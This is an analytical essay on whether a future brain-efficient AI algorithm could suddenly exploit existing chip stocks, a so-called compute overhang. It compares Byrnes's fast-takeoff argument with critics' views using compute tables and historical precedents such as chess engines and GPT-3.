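This second source of copies could almost disappear if an AI learned as efficiently as a person. Byrnes noticed that the ratio of training to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and he had no good explanation for the gap. Thirty years of a person's life is about 10^9 seconds, while Karnofsky's calculation used 10^16. If an AI needed only 10^9 seconds' worth of running compute to learn, a cluster that trained it in one year could run only about 30 copies. Nearly all the other copies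 would have to run on chips that companies had bought for something else.

### Would waiting make the jump bigger?

The supply of such chips grows every year, and if it grows 3.3 times a year, each year of delay in finding the algorithm would more than triple the number of copies that could start at once. The table begins with the projected 15 million instances at the end of 2026, assuming B = 10^15 and chips running at 30 per cent of peak speed. It also shows the results for the newer growth estimate of 2.5 times a year, and for growth of 1.5 times a year if spending stops rising.

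| Discovery at the end of | Stock grows 1.5× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| 2027 | 23 million | 38 million | 50 million |
| 2029 | 51 million | 230 million | 540 million |
| 2031 | 110 million | 1.5 billion | 5.9 billion |

Some people have concluded that building human-level AI sooner would be safer. Sandberg raised the idea in 2010, writing that if a late and sharp takeoff seemed likely, one response was to remove the obstacles in software early, though he thought this would be very hard. He also considered slowing the growth of computing power, but doubted that anyone would want to. Finally, he suggested speeding up brain emulation in the hope that hardware would be its last obstacle. The more recent memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives little hope for that plan, since emulation would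 probably need a worldwide moratorium on AI to have time to mature.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known case for moving sooner. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that if AGI came soon, it was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" (reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz also thought the overhang was plausibly smaller now than it would be later, and warned that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge it. That would be true if companies kept buying chips for other uses during the moratorium, but less so if they lost interest.

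Altman's readers disagreed about what he meant. One objected that developers have the most room to increase their spending on computing if AGI arrives early, so the overhang in that sense would be larger. Another took him to mean that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter then pointed out that ten years of continued research would differ from ten years of no research, because continued research would let AI use new hardware as it arrived.

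If the chips already run existing AI, the relative size of the jump depends on how much less computing the new algorithm needs for the same work. Suppose the chips supply uS FLOP/s, and doing one person's work takes B_old FLOP/s with existing AI and B with the new algorithm. The switch raises the work the chips do from that of uS/B_old people to that of uS/B people. That is an increase by a factor of B_old/B, which doesn't depend on the size of the stock. If existing AI needs a hundred times as much computing, the switch multiplies the work AI does by a hundred, whether the world has 20 million H100e or 200 million. Better versions of existing AI lower B_old and make the relative jump smaller. This doesn't hold for tasks that existing AI can't do at all, because the amount of AI work on those starts from zero and every additional chip makes the jump larger.

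Growth in the stock may also slow once AI firms have taken over most of the chip-making capacity that used to serve other products. TrendForce reported that AI might use 20 per cent of the world's capacity for making DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026. If that share grew 70 per cent a year, as capital spending at the largest cloud companies has, AI would use all of the capacity by about the end of 2029. New factories would delay that point, but once AI reached it, the stock could grow only as fast as the industry built factories and improved its chips.

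Byrnes replies differently, writing that "that horse has long ago left the barn". If one gaming PC can run a human-level AI, chips that can do so already have a great many owners, and holding back a few more years of production would not make the technology much easier to control. This argument depends on his low estimate of B. At B = 10^14, the chips of 2026 could already run 150 million instances at 30 per cent of peak. At 10^17, they could run only 150,000, and five more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would raise that to about 15 million. The argument for moving quickly is therefore strongest if a human-level AI needs a lot of computing, because the overhang is then still small enough for a delay to make a difference.

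OpenAI has since helped to increase the supply of chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out that Altman's efforts to raise money for chip manufacturing would enlarge the overhang he had warned about. Its author later commented on the post that OpenAI had made deals in 2025 for up to $1.5 trillion worth of computing. A company can use more chips to train better models, which raises the baseline, but the chips would also be available for any more efficient algorithm that came along.

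The company's public reasoning has also changed. Pachocki's September 2026 essay does not mention an overhang. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defenses against other AI, but says even this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards. If such slowdowns limited training but not chip sales, they would add to the overhang in the way Hadshar and Lintz described.

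In a 2010 post, Sandberg imagined hardware improving through Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and faster chips, while AI research stayed stuck. But most of today's stock of AI chips exists because AI research succeeded. At the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100e, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would cost roughly $340 billion to replace. Companies bought them largely to train and run language models and other current AI, and would have had little reason to buy so many without a product to sell. Byrnes is confident that AI able to do science at von Neumann's level will need important new ideas. If he is right, whoever finds those ideas will be able to use chips that were bought for language models.

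## Would the first brain-efficient AI arrive at full strength?

A compute overhang produces a sudden jump in AI labor only if the new algorithm goes from weak to human-level quickly. If early versions waste compute but are still useful, companies will start running them, and these AIs will do more work as researchers improve them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that the period between weak and human-level performance will be very short. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued for a slower takeoff in a comment on the essay.

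### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes believes language models will never do everything people can, such as founding a company and building it to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help. He doesn't defend this belief in the essay. If he is right, some other learning algorithm must be able to do such things, since people do them.

Byrnes's evidence that the algorithm could be fairly simple is the cortex. It consists of some 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all use roughly the same method to learn vision, language, movement and reasoning. He adds that the plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the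 African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a working copy, but so far they have built only toy simulations.

Byrnes places most of the remaining research before the point where the new kind of AI does anything impressive. Language models already do so much that few people will pay attention to a rival until it can do something language models can't. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He reads *AI 2027* as expecting millions of person-years for the same step.

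He thinks the second part would be short because the new AI would not learn by imitation. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which brings them close to human level quickly but offers no clear way past it. A brain-like AI would have to build human-level understanding from scratch, so any flaw that could keep it from becoming superhuman would already have kept it from being useful.

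Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He writes that getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more. An AI could also improve in ways that people can't, for example by adding neurons, running faster or merging what its copies have learned.

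Byrnes expects the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take zero to two years. Zero is possible because a single training run might pass both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. He thinks training from random weights to adult level would take a couple of weeks, since researchers would have made the algorithm fast and parallel while it was still obscure.

None of this requires AI that improves itself. Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

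rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a sharp takeoff from language models usually think that recalcitrance will rise, but that millions of AI researchers will raise optimization power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low after the discovery that human researchers would be enough for a sharp takeoff, and AI researchers would only shorten an already short period.

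He also doubts that developers would put early versions to work. Training would be so cheap that they wouldn't need revenue to fund it, and engineers would do better to spend their time on obvious improvements than on preparing a product. If so, the early versions would use up almost none of the overhang.

### What a lifetime of training would cost

The estimate of the brain's computing also gives an estimate for training. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person does in the first 30 years or so of life would need

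10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty such lifetimes.

A commenter on the essay estimated a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP and said this much computing cost about $200,000 and would probably cost about $30,000 five years later. The $200,000 figure seems reasonable for someone who owns the chips. At 30 per cent of peak speed, it works out to 72 cents per H100-hour, compared with the 64 cents calculated from the earlier figures for the chip and electricity. At the same price, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $670,000.

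| B (FLOP/s) | One lifetime of training (FLOP) | Cost | H100s needed to finish in two weeks, u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | $6,700 | 28 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | $67,000 | 280 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | $670,000 | 2,800 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | $67 million | 280,000 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | $670 billion | 2.8 billion |

Byrnes expects training to take less computing than the table suggests, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or a thousandth of what went into language models in 2022. He pictures researchers using at least ten H100s. If B is 10^14, ten H100s at peak speed are a hundred times as fast as a brain and would get through a billion seconds of experience in about four months. To finish in two weeks, researchers would need about eighty H100s or an AI that needed only an eighth as much experience as a person, and Byrnes assumes some combination of more chips and less experience.

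At the central value of B, training would not slow takeoff much. Many startups could afford a $670,000 run, and the 2,800 H100s it would need are less than 0.2 per cent of Colossus 2. If B were 10^17, only the largest developers could train the AI in two weeks, and a small group could not surprise everyone else.

The same figures show that, unless B is very high, a shortage of computing is not why people haven't found the algorithm. A developer that could train GPT-4 in 2022 could have run twenty lifetimes of brain-efficient learning instead.

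Another commenter asked why one lifetime should be the standard, when evolution needed vastly more experience to produce the brain. The first commenter gave the evolutionary standard some weight, but less than the lifetime one, because evolution seems extremely inefficient. A lifetime of experience is also what it takes to train an AI once someone has the algorithm, whereas evolution's total is one measure of how hard the algorithm is to find. The first commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20 per cent if progress with current methods fizzled out.

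### Weak versions first

Greenblatt's objection builds on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. As Byrnes summarizes the argument, anything that could lift an AI above human level, such as greater size, higher speed or more copies, could also make up for the flaws of an AI still below it. Developers would therefore run a flawed version on more chips as soon as that was worth the money, rather than wait for a brain-efficient algorithm, and running the AI would get cheaper as they fixed the flaws. In the slow takeoff Christiano describes, the world economy doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year.

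Greenblatt applies this to a new kind of AI. He expects a weaker version to come first, perhaps combined with language models, and to need an enormous cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research. This early system might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, although it would already be better than them at some tasks.

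The next table shows how much compute such a version would need to run if B is 10^15. It assumes that the projected stock of 50 million H100e runs at 30 per cent of peak speed and that every version has the same skill.

| Computing needed, compared with the brain | Instances the world's chips could run | Cost per instance-hour | Cost of one lifetime of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 15,000 | $2,100 | $670 million |
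| 100 times | 150,000 | $210 | $67 million |
| 10 times | 1.5 million | $21 | $6.7 million |
| Same | 15 million | $2 | $670,000 |

At $2,100 an hour, an AI with the skill of one person would be worth running almost only for research. At $210 it would compete with some lawyers and consultants, and at $21 with most skilled workers in rich countries. Companies would therefore have good reason to run between 150,000 and 1.5 million instances before the algorithm became as efficient as the brain. The number would still have to grow 10- to 100-fold, and the speed of takeoff would depend on how long the last improvements took.

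Christiano and Greenblatt's argument depends on most flaws only wasting computing, which more chips can make up for. It fails if flawed versions don't work at all, since extra chips may not help a program that lacks an essential part of the method.

Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero analogy. Chess and Go programs took many years to get from amateur level to beyond the best humans, and did quite well along the way by using human games and rules of thumb. AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that preceded AlphaZero, did improve quickly, going from about the thousandth-best player in the world to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that this kind of program gains 2 to 4 standard deviations of human Go skill for every tenfold increase in computing, so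 going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times more computing. For AI that matches top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

The time needed for a 300-fold increase in compute depends on the size of the first run. If a small group reached human level with 10^24 FLOP, Colossus 2 could complete a run 300 times larger in about eight days. If the first human-level run needed the world's largest cluster, developers would have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. Chips alone would take about six years at growth of 2.5 times a year. At Greenblatt's lower rate of improvement, the same gain in skill would require nearly 40,000 times the compute of the first run. Even starting from 10^24 FLOP, that would take Colossus 2 more than two and a half years.

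### What would slow it down?

In his main reply to Christiano, Byrnes challenges him to name the bottleneck. If an AI can easily be improved by making it bigger, running it faster and copying it, something else must keep it from becoming superintelligent for years. That obstacle would have to withstand hundreds of person-years of research, yet leave the AI good enough to impress people. Byrnes can't think of one. He adds that researchers who got stuck could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much more useful once someone understood roughly how the brain works.

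Greenblatt thinks it would take a long time to get from an algorithm that needs a thousand times as much computing as the brain to one that needs the same amount. In the meantime, developers might be limited by how fast they could move the AI onto more chips, or by how fast factories could make the chips. He grants that moving it could be quick if the data centers built for language models were still there. He considers it possible but unlikely that everything would work once someone understood the brain in outline, and especially unlikely before AI can automate AI research. Progress could be slow even if the core idea were simple. Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

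Byrnes examined that history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in July 2026 he added a note about it to his earlier essay. He describes two views of machine learning. In the first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, once researchers try to do something, they soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, apart from occasional shifts to a new kind of method. In the second, researchers keep finding improvements over thousands of person-years of work, and the efficiency gains add up to several orders of magnitude. Byrnes holds the first view, which supports the case for a sudden takeoff because a new method would soon be about as efficient as it could get.

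Byrnes argues that the history of language models supports this view, based partly on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). He attributes much of the improvement that did take many years to better training data and to the work of fitting ever larger models onto new chips. He says brain-like AI would depend on neither, and that cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas faster. He doesn't consider the comparison with language models strong evidence, and says he has never trained one himself.

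His post also gives Greenblatt some support. Byrnes guesses that fitting a program to its hardware can make a careless first version about 20 times faster, and that a further threefold speedup might still be possible many months later. If so, someone could build a system that used 20 times the compute it needed before anyone built an efficient one. By the table above, each instance would cost about $43 an hour, cheap enough for many kinds of skilled work. Developers might skip that stage if they could remove the waste within weeks, but on Byrnes's figures, part of it would last longer.

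### One insight or twenty?

Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably has many parts, because evolution can only make small changes to what already exists, and each change has to be useful to survive. The genome has plenty of room for, say, twenty innovations. If the brain relies on that many, AI researchers might find a few of them and get an AI that was very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take years. The commenter conceded that one innovation might account for most of the benefit.

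One reply was that researchers needn't find the parts in the order evolution added them. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of simpler working machines, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece might see nothing move until the last piece was in place. Rats may also have all the important parts already, in which case evolution made people smarter largely by adding more of those parts.

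Byrnes accepted that an unfinished algorithm would work badly, but replied that it would not do anything language models couldn't do until it was nearly finished, so the bad versions would all come while nobody was paying attention. The commenter saw no reason why all the hard work should come before that point. Byrnes's reply seems to be the weakest step in his case. The cortex is good evidence that a powerful algorithm exists, and the genome limits how complicated it can be, but neither shows how useful the algorithm would be with a fifth of its parts missing.

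Greenblatt also expects developers to make up for the missing parts of an incomplete brain-like method by combining it with a huge amount of language-model imitation, perhaps 10^26 FLOP, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a puzzling statement instead of asking what it means, as a person would. He compares today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well until a different method overtook them. Greenblatt replied that, on this analogy, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new method arrived. The new method would then take a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people, which is very different from a small group surprising the world.

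A more basic objection is that researchers may already know what makes the brain efficient. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has basically uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several newer network designs also perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, but not clearly better. The commenter took this as a sign that further gains will come mostly from scale. If so, there may be no single discovery that would suddenly make existing chips a hundred times more useful. But people invented these designs for the same task and trained them in much the same way, so the designs could all share a limit that the brain doesn't have.

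### Language models after the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why companies that spend billions on AI haven't found the algorithm yet. Nobody had proved this 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, despite a $1 million prize, but he thought the proof might still turn out to be simple. In the same essay, he predicted that language models would remain helpful research tools, like Google or a programming library, and would not become independent researchers.

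On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof counts against Byrnes's prediction. No programming library contributes to a result in this way, and AI also does a growing share of the research at the leading labs. Progress was fast too, since Anthropic had reported in August that Claude could not prove the Riemann Hypothesis when asked, though it found a new related result while trying. But Claude did not work alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the proof took months of repeated work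 under Alpöge's expert guidance.

So far the proof is not simple either. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and one number theorist told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. The proof may get shorter, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists a shortened version from November 25. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, which already runs to 265 pages and leaves thirteen steps unproved. If a brain-efficient algorithm resembled this proof, it would have many parts, as Byrnes's critics expect. AI might still find such an algorithm, since it can evidently handle ideas too long for any person to work through.

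No program can certify that an idea for a learning algorithm will work, as it could for a mathematical proof, so researchers have to run experiments. The cost of those experiments depends on B. If B is 10^15, $100 million would pay for about 150 full lifetimes of training, or far more small tests. If B is 10^17, it would pay for one lifetime. AI researchers would therefore search most effectively if B is low, which is also when the overhang is largest.

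In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how soon a new kind of AI might appear. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years has a t / (t + x) chance of lasting at least x more. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so by this rule there was a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there was a 25 per cent chance within about five years and a 50 per cent chance within about sixteen. Alexander thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will add to them. These estimates don't cover whether the next big advance would be as efficient as the brain.

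Alexander agrees with Byrnes that existing chips would let a new method spread quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. But he doesn't expect a jump. He thinks the leading labs won't risk a new method while larger language models keep getting better. If they stop improving, he expects the labs to try ideas they already have, and after a few months of confusion, progress to continue from where language models left off, at the same rate.

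He gives little reason why the rate should stay the same. His prediction fits a modest improvement better than a brain-efficient algorithm, which could let the labs' clusters do far more work. Byrnes's researchers work on toy models and small clusters, so they also wouldn't have to wait for the labs to change course.

The labs may also add the brain's advantages to language models one at a time. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a dispute over how hard continual learning would be to achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered it a major obstacle that would take more than a few years to overcome. Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Each advantage added this way would make the gain from a later discovery smaller.

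As language models improve, a new kind of AI also has to do more before it stops being "seemingly irrelevant". Byrnes counts his two years from when the new AI does something impressive that language models can't. In 2025 that might have meant original mathematics. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a new method would have to be much better before anyone noticed it, so it would already be closer to superintelligence when the two years began. The new AI could seem to come from nowhere, yet add less to the work that AI was already doing.

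Byrnes replies that progress before the discovery doesn't matter much. He uses "free energy" to mean opportunities that a smarter AI could exploit, including profitable businesses that nobody has started and chips whose rental price nobody has bid up. Existing AI would use up some of these, but a far more capable AI would find others. He argues that even if progress came in three or five steps, at least one would be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

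Greenblatt's account better fits the order of events as of 2026, because language models became valuable researchers before any brain-like method appeared. Takeoff could still be fast. Suppose human researchers would need five years to remove a thousandfold inefficiency, improving efficiency about fourfold each year. Cutting the computing an AI needs from 100 times the brain's to equal the brain's would then take a little over three years. If AI researchers made that work go five times faster, it would take eight months, and the number of instances that existing chips could run would rise from 150,000 to 15 million in that time.

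## Have better algorithms released unused computing power before?

Better software has repeatedly let old hardware do far more, but in the best-measured cases the gains took years to arrive. For example, a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop PC could have matched the world champion, but programmers needed about two more decades to write it.

### Chess on old computers

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It won mostly through speed, because its software was simple by today's standards. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from 2020, estimates how much hardware a better program would have needed. The post reports 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. It then uses old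 benchmarks to work out when ordinary PCs became fast enough for each level of play.

Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 PC from 1994 could do 70 million. Better software could therefore have beaten the champion three years earlier, on a desktop computer. At other levels of play, the gap was at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing. It was smaller on the slowest machines, which can't examine many positions whatever program they run. The test also gave every copy the same amount of memory, which may be more than the oldest PCs had.

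If someone had released Stockfish 8 in 1997, many home computers could have played at Kasparov's level within days. Chess programs actually improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the rating of the best program on a Swedish list never jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. In hindsight, any steadily improving software will seem to have had an overhang. If the computing a task needs halves every year, a program written ten years later will need about a thousandth as much, even without a sudden jump.

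A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, measured how quickly chess software improved. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021, an improvement of 1.5 times a year. Affordable processors became eight times as fast over the same period, so software accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the gain in playing strength. The tests covered only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

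Newer algorithms don't always suit older machines. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level of play on a 1990s PC, and its larger networks might not have run on that hardware. A brain-efficient algorithm could have the same problem if it needed more memory than today's chips have.

### GPT-3 and the money to make it bigger

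GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $5 million in computing to train and perhaps another $10 million in labor. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post from that year, compared this with the roughly $100 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital investment. A company could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger, and with cheaper chips the same money might pay for one 1,000 times larger. The author expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger within months.

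The post also discussed possible obstacles. Text seemed plentiful, since a project 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens and the world's books alone contained more words than that. The supply of chips was a more serious problem. GPT-3 had used hardware worth about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers, so several companies attempting projects 100 times larger could have bought everything Nvidia made. Factories would have struggled to increase production within months.

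Nine months later, no company had announced a model trained with anything close to 100 times as much computing. The author admitted that the prediction was well short of being met, and that the people controlling budgets had been much harder to persuade than expected. One commenter had already suggested a reason: OpenAI was betting that larger models would keep getting better, but its main rivals didn't believe they would.

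Companies did eventually build the larger models. By the post's figures, training GPT-3 took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4, trained in 2022, took about 40 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes a little over three years and a 1,000-fold increase about five. Much larger models were therefore affordable, as the post claimed, but companies took longer to build them than it predicted.

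Second Thoughts describes other resources that were ready before ChatGPT. People had already digitized vast amounts of text, and most office work had moved from paper to computers. The essay compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

Most of the overhang after GPT-3 consisted of money and manufacturing capacity, and companies have drawn on it over about six years. Developers could copy digital text almost immediately, but factories still had to make the AI chips. We can therefore infer little from this slow release about how quickly a new algorithm could spread across chips that already exist. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's DRAM manufacturing capacity in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027, while TrendForce projects 20 per cent for 2026. If the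 higher forecast is right, little spare manufacturing capacity remains.

### How fast does the computing requirement fall?

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to the same level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times less per year. An analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 is at the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that this analysis found the computing requirement halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell 2.7-fold a year. For image recognition, the requirement halved about every nine months.

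Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combined results from many tests and estimated a sixfold fall each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less computing later developers need to match an ability that somebody else has already reached. One commenter on the post objected that a few models, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, produced most of this result. Their makers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily be more efficient.

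Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of ten times a year for the growth in AI software efficiency, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Ho doesn't put much trust in any particular figure. One of his earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

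The size of a compute overhang depends on how much compute it takes to run an AI, not to train one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of using openly available models that reached a given test score. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found that the price improved about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this kind of estimate.

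In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Someone must build the larger, more expensive model first, so this kind of progress supports Greenblatt's expectation that expensive versions will come before cheap ones.

The table shows how long a hundredfold reduction would take at several of these rates.

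| Measurement | Reduction per year | Time for a 100-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 56 months |
| Running openly available models (*The Price of Progress*) | 3 times | 50 months |
| Training frontier models (Epoch AI) | 6 times | 31 months |
| Training, including later refinement (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10 times | 24 months |
| Catching up with earlier models (MIRI, high estimate) | 60 times | 13 months |

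An algorithm that needed a hundredth of the computing power existing AI uses would therefore deliver one to five years of ordinary progress at once. If researchers reached the same efficiency at the usual pace, companies would have those years to adopt the improvements as they arrived.

### Many small steps or a few large ones?

A steady average can include an occasional large advance. To look for one, Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so a set whose individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only a 7.9-fold gain when combined.

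The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an earlier type of neural network, with transformers, and it grew with scale. A transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as an LSTM to reach an easy target and a 29th as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the estimated saving was 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold. Together, these multiply to about 1,300-fold, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else.

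Ho warns that these figures rely on a very large extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the largest runs they are meant to describe used about a million times more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used historical data and estimated that the transformer provided about 20 per cent of the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress. The newer experiments put its share at about 70 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

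Small improvements can still add up when model size stays fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, programmers try to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most records in the contest's medium-sized category beat the previous one by a modest factor. The contest results and earlier progress since 2019 are together consistent with a gain of about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 30-fold in seven years.

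Byrnes checked his own account against nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. This breakdown is a guess, but it shows how several smaller improvements could produce a large drop without one big breakthrough.

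The transformer is the best precedent here for a large algorithmic advance, but it did not cause a sudden jump in AI labor. Alexander pointed out that developers first had to scale up, which they have now done. The transformer's slow spread is therefore only weak evidence that the next advance would also spread slowly.

The same experiments make it less likely that a small group would find such an advance in today's kind of model. At about 10^18 FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, Gundlach estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of only about 1.6 a year from 2012 to 2023. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models and found that training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance at the frontier. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the link between scale and efficiency as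 weak evidence against projecting past progress into the future. If old gains came from applying a few ideas at larger scale, their smooth growth is little help in predicting when somebody will find another idea.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, provide a more recent test. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they brought as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. This change of method sped up progress, but reasoning models are still language models, and we can't tell from improvements within one family of methods how far ahead a different family would start.

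### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in 5, a 95-year jump.

Twenty of the trends jumped more than ten years ahead at least once, and 15 jumped more than a hundred. In 12 trends, or about a third, a jump of over a hundred years clearly broke with an established trend. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is a rough upper limit for technology in general. Even among the chosen trends, such jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years per trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning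 boom in 2012, did not cause even a ten-year jump, though the comparison had only two years of earlier data.

These base rates are hard to apply to AI because its software improves so quickly. At threefold a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be a gain of nearly 60,000-fold. A new algorithm that made existing chips a hundred times more useful overnight would be only about four years ahead of trend, so AI Impacts would not count it as a jump, even though it could increase the number of AI workers a hundredfold.

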